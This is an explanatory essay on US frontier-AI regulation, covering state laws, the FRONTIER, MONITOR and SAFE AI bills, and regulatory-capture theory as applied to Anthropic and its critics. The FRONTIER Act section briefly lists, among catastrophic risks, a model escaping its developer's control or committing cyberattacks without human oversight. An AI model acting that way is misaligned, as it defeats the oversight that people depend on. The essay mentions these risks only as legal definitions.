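# AI companies that shape their own safety regulation: regulatory capture, good intentions and distrust of government

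## The companies, laws and proposals in dispute

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, and several of them have asked legislators to regulate that work. Their request has started an argument in the United States, where critics of the companies suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics of the government doubt that officials would use authority over AI fairly. By December 2026, a few states had passed laws regulating this work, and members of Congress had proposed several rival bills, but Congress had enacted none.

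### Frontier developers and Anthropic

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Statutes usually set a more precise threshold based on computing power, covering a developer once it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the measures also set a revenue or spending threshold, so that the heavier duties apply to large firms and not to start-ups. The companies named most often are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and most lists add Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

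Computing power is only an indirect measure of a model's danger. In a statement backing California's SB 53, Anthropic (2025) accepted the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

The dispute centres on Anthropic because it sells frontier models, called Claude, while warning that such models could cause catastrophes and lobbying for laws to reduce the danger. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the reasoning is that a company at the front of the field gains influence in Washington and can use it to argue for adequate rules. Under that plan, commercial success and political influence strengthen each other, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a public-spirited proposal from a self-interested one. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of regulatory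 capture in 2025. In October 2026, safety advocates, who had often been Anthropic's allies, criticised a draft federal bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers, after it leaked to the press.

### The state laws

California tried first with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Penalties would have run up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, with too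 little regard for where people would use them.

Newsom then convened a working group of academics and industry experts, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before they deploy a powerful new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

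SB 53 does not let the state stop a model's release. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can penalize the company for violating it. In its endorsement, Anthropic acknowledged that the requirements would put into law what it and many other frontier companies already did, but argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A company that already complies gives up little at first under such a law, but it and its competitors lose the freedom to stop complying later.

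New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition of amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

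Illinois's SB 315 passed the legislature in the spring of 2026. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper groups it with the California and New York laws, with the large difference that only Illinois requires third-party audits. Governor JB Pritzker was expected to sign it in early June, and by late July congressional sponsors were listing it among the state laws they meant to displace.

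### The federal agencies

Most of the federal proposals would give the new powers to the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models and works on voluntary standards. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. Congress has not yet authorized it by statute, so its duties depend largely on whichever administration is in office. The Commerce Department also administers export controls on technology, which have become part of the dispute over how the government treats AI companies.

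The Defense Department buys AI systems for military use. In 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a procurement designation that excludes a supplier from government work on security grounds.

The executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December the administration's approach had become stricter. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a licensing regime in all but name, and report that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Even some people who want regulation worry about the legal basis for such action. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticised an earlier federal intervention against an AI company because it relied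 on improvised and possibly questionable authority and gave the company no due process. LawAI asked for legislation to fix this.

### Preemption and the draft of June 2026

A federal law can displace state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. States may demand more than the federal law does if Congress sets its requirements as a floor, but not if it sets them as a ceiling.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, where development meant whatever a developer does before deployment. Training comes before deployment, so California could no longer have enforced AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training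 data, according to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. A state law on how a chatbot must treat its users would have survived, because it governs the product in use.

In exchange, the draft would have imposed federal duties, many copied from the states. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would publish safety frameworks and hire an "independent verification organization", an outside evaluator licensed by CAISI, to check them twice a year. They would have to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours, and violations could cost $1 million a day. The draft would have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year for three years, after which its powers would expire.

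The sponsors wanted a single standard. They argued that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all fifty, so a person's protection should not depend on their zip code. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, answered that the draft turned what had been a floor into a federal ceiling while states were doing work that Congress had not done. The trade group NetChoice supported the effort in general but called the auditing rules aggressive and worried about trade secrets. Within hours, the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft.

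### The FRONTIER Act, in July and after

In July, Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier provisions from the draft and introduced them as a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Duties added |
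|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit of compliance with it; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
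| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

Unlike the June draft's revenue test, the spending test covers a company that has raised billions but sold little. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

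At the top tier of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an evaluator must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The decision depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment, and the developer chooses the evaluator. The bill addresses this by setting conditions on the evaluator's license. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding, and it can lose the license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected.

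A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. This official could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

The July bill also contains blocking power, the legal authority to stop a model from being released or used. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify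 the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, against $1 million for breaches of the reporting and audit rules, and a willful breach would be a crime.

The July bill kept preemption in a narrower form. States could not impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, and the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. AB 2013, which concerns training data, would probably have survived this version. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal penalties. In September LegiScan's page *US HB9925* still showed the bill in committee.

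That month a coalition organised around Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and minimum requirements that states could add to. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act meets the last request because it no longer preempts stronger state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, it keeps a regulator in the Commerce Department, independent verification and a power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The name "FRONTIER Act" can therefore refer to either a bipartisan bill that overrides state law or a Democratic one that leaves stronger state law in place.

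### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two further proposals appeared in late 2026, and neither preempts stronger state laws. In the week before December 4, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations for testing. Under a license like this, a release waits until the government agrees, whereas under an emergency power it goes ahead unless the government steps in.

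The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It is the only one of the three current proposals with sponsors from both parties. They published an outline on November 19, 2026, and the draft about two weeks later. The draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Violations would bring civil penalties, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

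The draft also covers pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the current bills and criticize it mainly for delay. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

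### The questions behind the bills

One of the three main questions in dispute is whom these measures serve. An audit requirement may protect the public but also burden a company's rivals more than the company that asked for it. A federal limit on how strict state laws can be may spare developers tougher rules.

Another question is whether a well-meaning company can regulate itself, or write the rules for its industry. SB 53 partly allows this, since it enforces frameworks that the companies draft. Rep. Sara Jacobs rejected the idea in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

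Her alternative gives the power to the state, which raises the question of whether the government can be trusted with it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss, could keep a company's main product off the market.

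## What regulatory capture is, and what would prove it

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, a term that scholars have defined in several ways. Almost any company that lobbies successfully is guilty of it under the loosest definition, but researchers have trouble proving that even the textbook example meets the strictest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says critics misuse the term. Whether he is right depends partly on which definition they mean.

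### How the theory developed

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein described regulatory agencies as having a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger at an industry pushes Congress to create an agency, which at first pursues the industry vigorously. The public then loses interest, but the firms do not. The agency's staff deal with those firms every day, come to depend on their cooperation, and by old age mostly protect the industry's position. One inspiration for this account was an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railroads could make use of the commission and it would take their side more readily as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014)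 that the letter is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not of what the commission later did.

In Bernstein's account, the agency starts out honest. The Chicago economist George Stigler dropped that assumption in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but people who use it today usually have his idea in mind.

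Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash attracts new firms that take a share of it, which is how Stigler explained why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a direct subsidy. The quotas cost the country $5 billion a year or more. Voters put up with such policies because each voter loses too little to make it worth finding out about them, while the firms stand to gain enough to pay for a campaign.

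Stigler tested the theory in two ways, and his evidence was thinner than his famous sentence suggests. The first test used the weight limits that states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits where trucks competed with them, mainly on short hauls. The limits were in fact higher in states with longer rail hauls, more trucks on farms and better roads, and for four-wheel trucks these three factors accounted for about half the variation between states. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, and at 14,000 if it served only one. The second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave much weaker results. Over half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

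Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, replaced Stigler's outright winner with a balance in 1976. In his model a politician sets a regulated price *p* to maximise political support *S*. Support falls when the price rises, because consumers resent it, and grows with the industry's profit *π*. At the politician's best price, the support gained from slightly more profit equals the support lost from a slightly higher price:

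∂S/∂π × dπ/dp = −∂S/∂p

The right-hand side is positive, so raising the price above this level would increase profit. The politician therefore sets a lower price than a monopolist would. The industry earns more than it would under competition, but less than the maximum profit.

In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 model, a firm gains from winning over an agency because the agency can hide information from Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low, but Congress does not. Congress must therefore offer terms that even a high-cost firm could accept, which gives a low-cost firm a surplus. Sometimes the agency finds evidence of the true cost. If the evidence shows low costs, publishing it would end the surplus, so the firm will offer the agency's officials anything up to that amount, perhaps as future jobs, to keep quiet. Congress can prevent this by rewarding officials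 for producing evidence, by at least as much as the firm could offer them for hiding it. Or it can offer terms that leave the firm a smaller surplus to protect, though these also weaken its incentive to cut costs.

A frontier developer's private knowledge is more about what its models can do than what they cost, but an official or evaluator who discovers a danger is in a similar position. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses Thomas Metcalf's argument that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

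### The standard of proof

*Law Proofing the Future* also quotes the broadest definition in common use, from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, for whom capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. The legal scholar Sidney Shapiro narrows this to agencies that consistently adopt the policies regulated firms favour. Neither definition asks whether the public lost anything. Carpenter and Moss do ask. For them, capture means that regulation, as written or as applied, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards that of the industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

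1. State what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

People disagree about how to identify the public interest. Some would look to what democratic majorities decide over time, others to economists' calculations of welfare. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture would then mean shifting policy away from a statute's purpose.

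The demand for evidence of intent is a response to Stigler, who told researchers to deduce a law's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so researchers who look for winners will always find them. A firm may also gain through coincidence, an official's mistake, or a rule that serves the public and happens to suit the firm.

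Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard will miss some real cases, since companies seldom document an intention to harm the public. They accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. That is sensible for a historian assigning blame, but a legislator drafting a bill can reasonably guard against capture without proof that anyone has yet attempted it, for example by barring evaluators from taking developers' money.

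### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Stigler's followers often treated capture as a reason to abolish the regulation. In the book's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter use a simple formula to show why this need not follow. A rule with benefits *B* and costs *K* is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some cut-off, which is zero if the only alternative is no rule. Capture does harm *C* to the rule, by reducing its benefits or adding costs. Capture is strong if *B* − *K* − *C* is below the cut-off, and weak if it is not. If a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, capture that does 15 of harm leaves a rule worth 25, which the public should keep and try to repair. If the harm is 50, the public would be better off without the rule.

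Whether capture is weak or strong depends on its effect on the public, so a rule written entirely to please an industry could still be only weakly captured. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Their evidence comes mainly from case studies of American agencies.

Capture can also remove rules. Carpenter and Moss call capture "corrosive" when firms push regulation or its enforcement below what the public interest requires. They believe this has become more common than the older kind, in which established firms use regulation to keep newcomers out. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, concluded from the same change that the word "capture" was no longer useful, because firms that fight regulation are not trying to control it. Carpenter and Moss keep the word but widen its meaning. When corrosive capture is severe, the remedy may be a new regulator. After the Deepwater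 Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department broke up and replaced the agency that had overseen offshore drilling.

Carpenter and Moss give preemption as one example of corrosion. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss are slower to call it capture when elected legislators weaken regulation, because voters can hold legislators to account. By that reasoning, the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act would have been harder to call capture than an agency ruling with the same effect, even if developers had asked for the clause.

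### Lobbying, coalitions and shared assumptions

A company's lobbying may fail, or it may persuade officials of something true. Regulators of a complex industry often depend on it for information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown in a model that the resulting policy can favour the industry even when the regulators pursue the public interest. That policy may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

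In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a different pattern, which he named "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers could give them money. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI. It argues that campaigners shape how officials first understand a new technology, which gives industry lobbyists an opening to turn the resulting rules to their advantage. Yandle's pattern describes who supports a law, so a law that fits it may still be good. Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it both makes the moral case and sells the regulated product.

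Cultural capture, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, occurs when officials come to see the world as the industry does because they identify with its people, admire their status or move in the same circles. The officials still believe they are serving the public. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if the public suffers and the firms deliberately cultivated the outlook. Their definition excludes many of the cases that worry Kwak, because officials can absorb an industry's assumptions without anyone having planned it, though the damage may be just as great.

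Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider. A developer that publishes a voluntary safety policy gives legislators a template for a law. The template may be good, and the company may have written it in good faith. But legislators who start from it may never seriously consider requiring licences or government tests.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Economists cite it more readily than any other example of capture, so it shows how much evidence is needed to meet the strict standard.

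The public interest is fairly easy to state here, because travellers wanted cheap and frequent flights. Policy clearly departed from it. Stigler reported in 1971 that the board had allowed no new trunk airlines, meaning large carriers on the main routes, since its creation in 1938. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged much less for similar distances.

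Intent and action are harder to establish. At Senate hearings in 1975 Donald Baker, an antitrust official at the Justice Department, testified that regulatory agencies had generally been "influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate" and had used their discretion to favour those people. His testimony described a pattern but did not trace any particular decision to something an airline did. Board members could have reached the same decisions because they believed open competition would ruin the carriers. Carpenter and Moss think the board comes closer than any other American case to meeting their full standard, but they judge that even here proof of industry action and intent "remains elusive".

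Without waiting for that proof, Congress passed a law in 1978 that ended the board's control over entry and fares, and the board later closed. Evidence that the policy hurt travellers was enough to justify changing it.

### When a firm profits from a good rule

The board did little for the public by keeping out new firms. Health and safety rules are harder to judge, because they can protect people and help large firms at once. Peltzman later made this point, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which big companies can afford far more easily than small ones. When a firm gains from burdens that fall harder on its competitors, economists call it raising rivals' costs.

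American limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers, show how hard it is to prove capture. The large mills bought the equipment they needed to comply and then stopped asking for changes to the rule. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that the mills had come to value the rule as a barrier to newcomers, who would have to make the same investment. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the difficulty of changing any federal rule, or broad public support could equally explain the mills' silence.

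Even if Viscusi was right about the motive, the workers still breathed cleaner air. In the formula above, *C* includes only the harm the mills did by changing the rule or blocking an improvement to it. If they had secured a requirement for an expensive machine when a cheaper one protected workers equally well, *C* would include the extra cost. If they defended a rule that would have been the same without them, *C* would be zero, however large their profits. An investigator therefore has to go through the rule clause by clause, look for burdens on competitors that protect nobody, and find out who asked for them.

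In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which limited the room for new stations. Later writers treated this as a classic case of capture by existing broadcasters. David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. The broadcasters had little need to, because listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision as a way to keep costs down and reception good.

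### Evidence from AI policy

The most direct study of capture in American AI policy predates the state laws. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. Four of the interviews were with Europeans, and none of the experts worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed the experts a table of channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

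| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or computing resources that tilt research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about models | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
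| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events, ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. They mainly feared corrosive capture, meaning weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those played it down. One said that developers had not yet succeeded commercially, but that reason no longer holds, since the FRONTIER Act now has a tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little on compliance while its competitors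 have to catch up. That motive could explain Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, but so could the company's own explanation.

These counts show how many experts named a channel, but they are weak evidence of how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and the experts were responding to a list. They also gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they did not share an account of the public interest, which a finding of capture requires. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture made during an ongoing debate can be premature. They also question the sincerity of some accusers, since companies that oppose regulation have an interest in calling it capture.

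Two larger studies followed in 2026. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorted the industry's tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument in defence of these tactics was that regulation stifles innovation. The mechanisms are very broad, and include hype about technology and breaches of copyright law as well as lobbying. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned capture, and found the other 75, all from Reuters, by systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs, so their work is best used as a list of things to look for.

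Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the evidence each one cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. The study covers only public comments, and it leaves out attached reports, where a company might well put its technical material. Private meetings, which several of the experts in the 2024 interviews described, leave no comparable public record.

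### Capturing a regulator that does not yet exist

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the office does not exist yet, and CAISI still has no statutory basis. An agency with no past cannot have completed Bernstein's life cycle, and a firm cannot buy an official's silence, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, until there is an official who has learned something it wants hidden.

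A company can, however, influence the law that creates the office. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture if it meets their other conditions, and they note that Stigler's main examples, truck weights and occupational licences, came mostly from legislatures. A single statute can arguably fit the words "consistently or repeatedly", because it governs every later decision made under it. Carpenter and Moss add that once a statute favours an industry, it is extremely difficult for other forces to turn its administration back towards the public. The July FRONTIER Act's bar on lowering the thresholds for coverage may be an example, since it would bind even an Under Secretary who wanted to lower them. Anyone alleging capture would still have to show that a company sought that clause.

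Capture is harder to prove at this stage because there is no settled policy to compare with the new one. Carpenter's method of inferring the public interest from statutes does not help where Congress has passed none. A critic would have to compare the new policy with the law that legislators would have written without the company's influence. Nobody can observe that law directly, so the nearest substitute is to compare successive drafts. The governor's amendments to New York's RAISE Act, for example, moved it towards lighter rules by removing its ban on releasing the riskiest models. To call this capture, a critic would still have to show that the ban would have served the public and that developers' lobbying helped to remove it.

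## The argument that safety rules protect the company that asks for them

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

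By August 2026 Sacks had left that post and was attacking the idea of a federal regulator. He wrote that any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval, while China would not impose the same delay on its own companies. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises the underlying accusation that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which then eliminate competition from start-ups and freely downloadable models.

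The argument is stronger if it leaves out the claim that Anthropic is lying. A company could believe all its own warnings and still prefer, among the possible safeguards, the ones that cost it least and its competitors most. In that form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Complying with safety rules costs about the same whatever a company's size, so large companies hardly feel it.
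2. Anthropic asks for rules that it already meets.
3. Its warnings about dangerous AI also advertise how powerful its products are.
4. Commercial advantage therefore explains its advocacy.

The people making this argument have interests too. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Gavin Baker, an investor who runs Atreides Management, started the August exchange on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker repeated a rumour that Amodei expected Anthropic to become the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it, and Baker later accepted that it was wrong. People who invest in start-ups generally gain when start-ups face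 fewer rules. Both they and Anthropic have a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make either side wrong.

### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up, and then has to recover its losses. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately. Competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more, so the firm can raise its own price or take some of their customers, even if none of them goes bankrupt.

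One of their examples came from coal mining, where small operators had accused the large companies of agreeing with the miners' union on high wages for the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton, so a wage rise increased their costs less than those of the small mines.

The firm's own costs may rise as well, so the strategy needs a condition. Suppose a firm sells a quantity *q*. The rule adds Δ*C* to its total costs, and the trouble it causes competitors lets the firm charge Δ*P* more for each unit. The firm gains if

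*q* × Δ*P* > Δ*C*

A developer with $50 billion in revenue that spends $20 million on compliance would recover the money if its prices rose by 0.04%. Critics are therefore right that a company could recover the cost of a rule even if the rule weakened competition only very slightly.

The argument's first premise, that compliance costs are fixed, creates a problem for it. A competitor that must pay $20 million a year however much it sells faces no extra cost in serving one more customer, so if it stays in business it has little reason to raise its prices. A rule that added a cost to every use of a model, such as a duty to monitor each conversation, would push up competitors' prices directly. A fixed cost helps the larger firm only if it drives a competitor out, keeps a newcomer from starting or uses up cash that a competitor would have spent on better models. Anyone who says that compliance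 costs are fixed therefore has to name the companies that would leave or never enter.

### What an exemption does to the burden

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every company $20 million a year. The figure is only an illustration.

| Company's yearly revenue | Share of revenue spent on compliance, no exemption | Share if the law exempts revenue up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
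| $500 million | 4% | Nothing at $500 million, 4% just above it |
| $50 million | 40% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, compliance costs the smallest company a thousand times more, relative to revenue, than it costs the largest. A threshold like the one in SB 53 removes that burden for the smallest company, but the company in the middle row faces the full cost as soon as it crosses the threshold. If that company keeps 20 cents of every dollar as profit, it earns $100 million on revenue of $500 million. One more dollar of sales costs it $20 million, a fifth of its profit. Its revenue would have to reach $600 million before it earned as much, after compliance, as it did at the threshold.

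American accounting rules provide evidence of both effects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made public companies audit their internal financial controls, and regulators delayed that duty for the smallest. Audits cost small companies more relative to their revenue. The Government Accountability Office found that in 2004 companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, against $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion. But in 2009 the accounting researchers Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that some companies below the exemption limit stayed there by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders.

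A fast-growing AI company is less likely to do this, because its investors value growth far more than this year's profit. Revenue is also a poor measure of what such a company can afford. The July FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits only of developers that have at least $50 million in revenue and spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. A cost of $20 million is 40% of that minimum revenue, as in the table, but 6% of that minimum spending. Companies would not welcome the cost, but it is unlikely to stop any that can raise a billion dollars.

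The real cost may be well below $20 million. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the EU's AI Act, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the law, used the study to argue that a business with €10 million in sales could lose 40% of its profit. The researchers who conducted the study objected that many companies already had such systems and would not pay the full cost. The estimates were for products such as hiring software. Testing a frontier model takes scarcer experts and more computing power, so the figures are a guide only to the cost of the paperwork.

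The largest cost for a leading developer may be delay, which rises with revenue, unlike a fixed cost. Suppose a new model would add 10% to the sales of a company with $50 billion in revenue. Each month of waiting for approval costs it roughly $417 million, more than 20 times the compliance bill in the example. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a month's delay costs about $4 million. Paperwork rules favour large companies, but rules that delay the release of the best models can cost them the most. Sacks's "DMV for AI" is mainly an objection to rules that cause delay, but his charge that only Anthropic could easily comply fits paperwork rules better.

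### Start-ups, large rivals and open models

In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He pointed to the exemptions in the California bills and said that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was too low. He also said that the company had asked federal officials to test the most advanced models more strictly than less advanced ones. The bills do contain the exemptions, so the claim that SB 53 crushes small start-ups is wrong. The exemptions are weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because a bill that spares start-ups meets less opposition, and a company that cared only about its own position might support them too.

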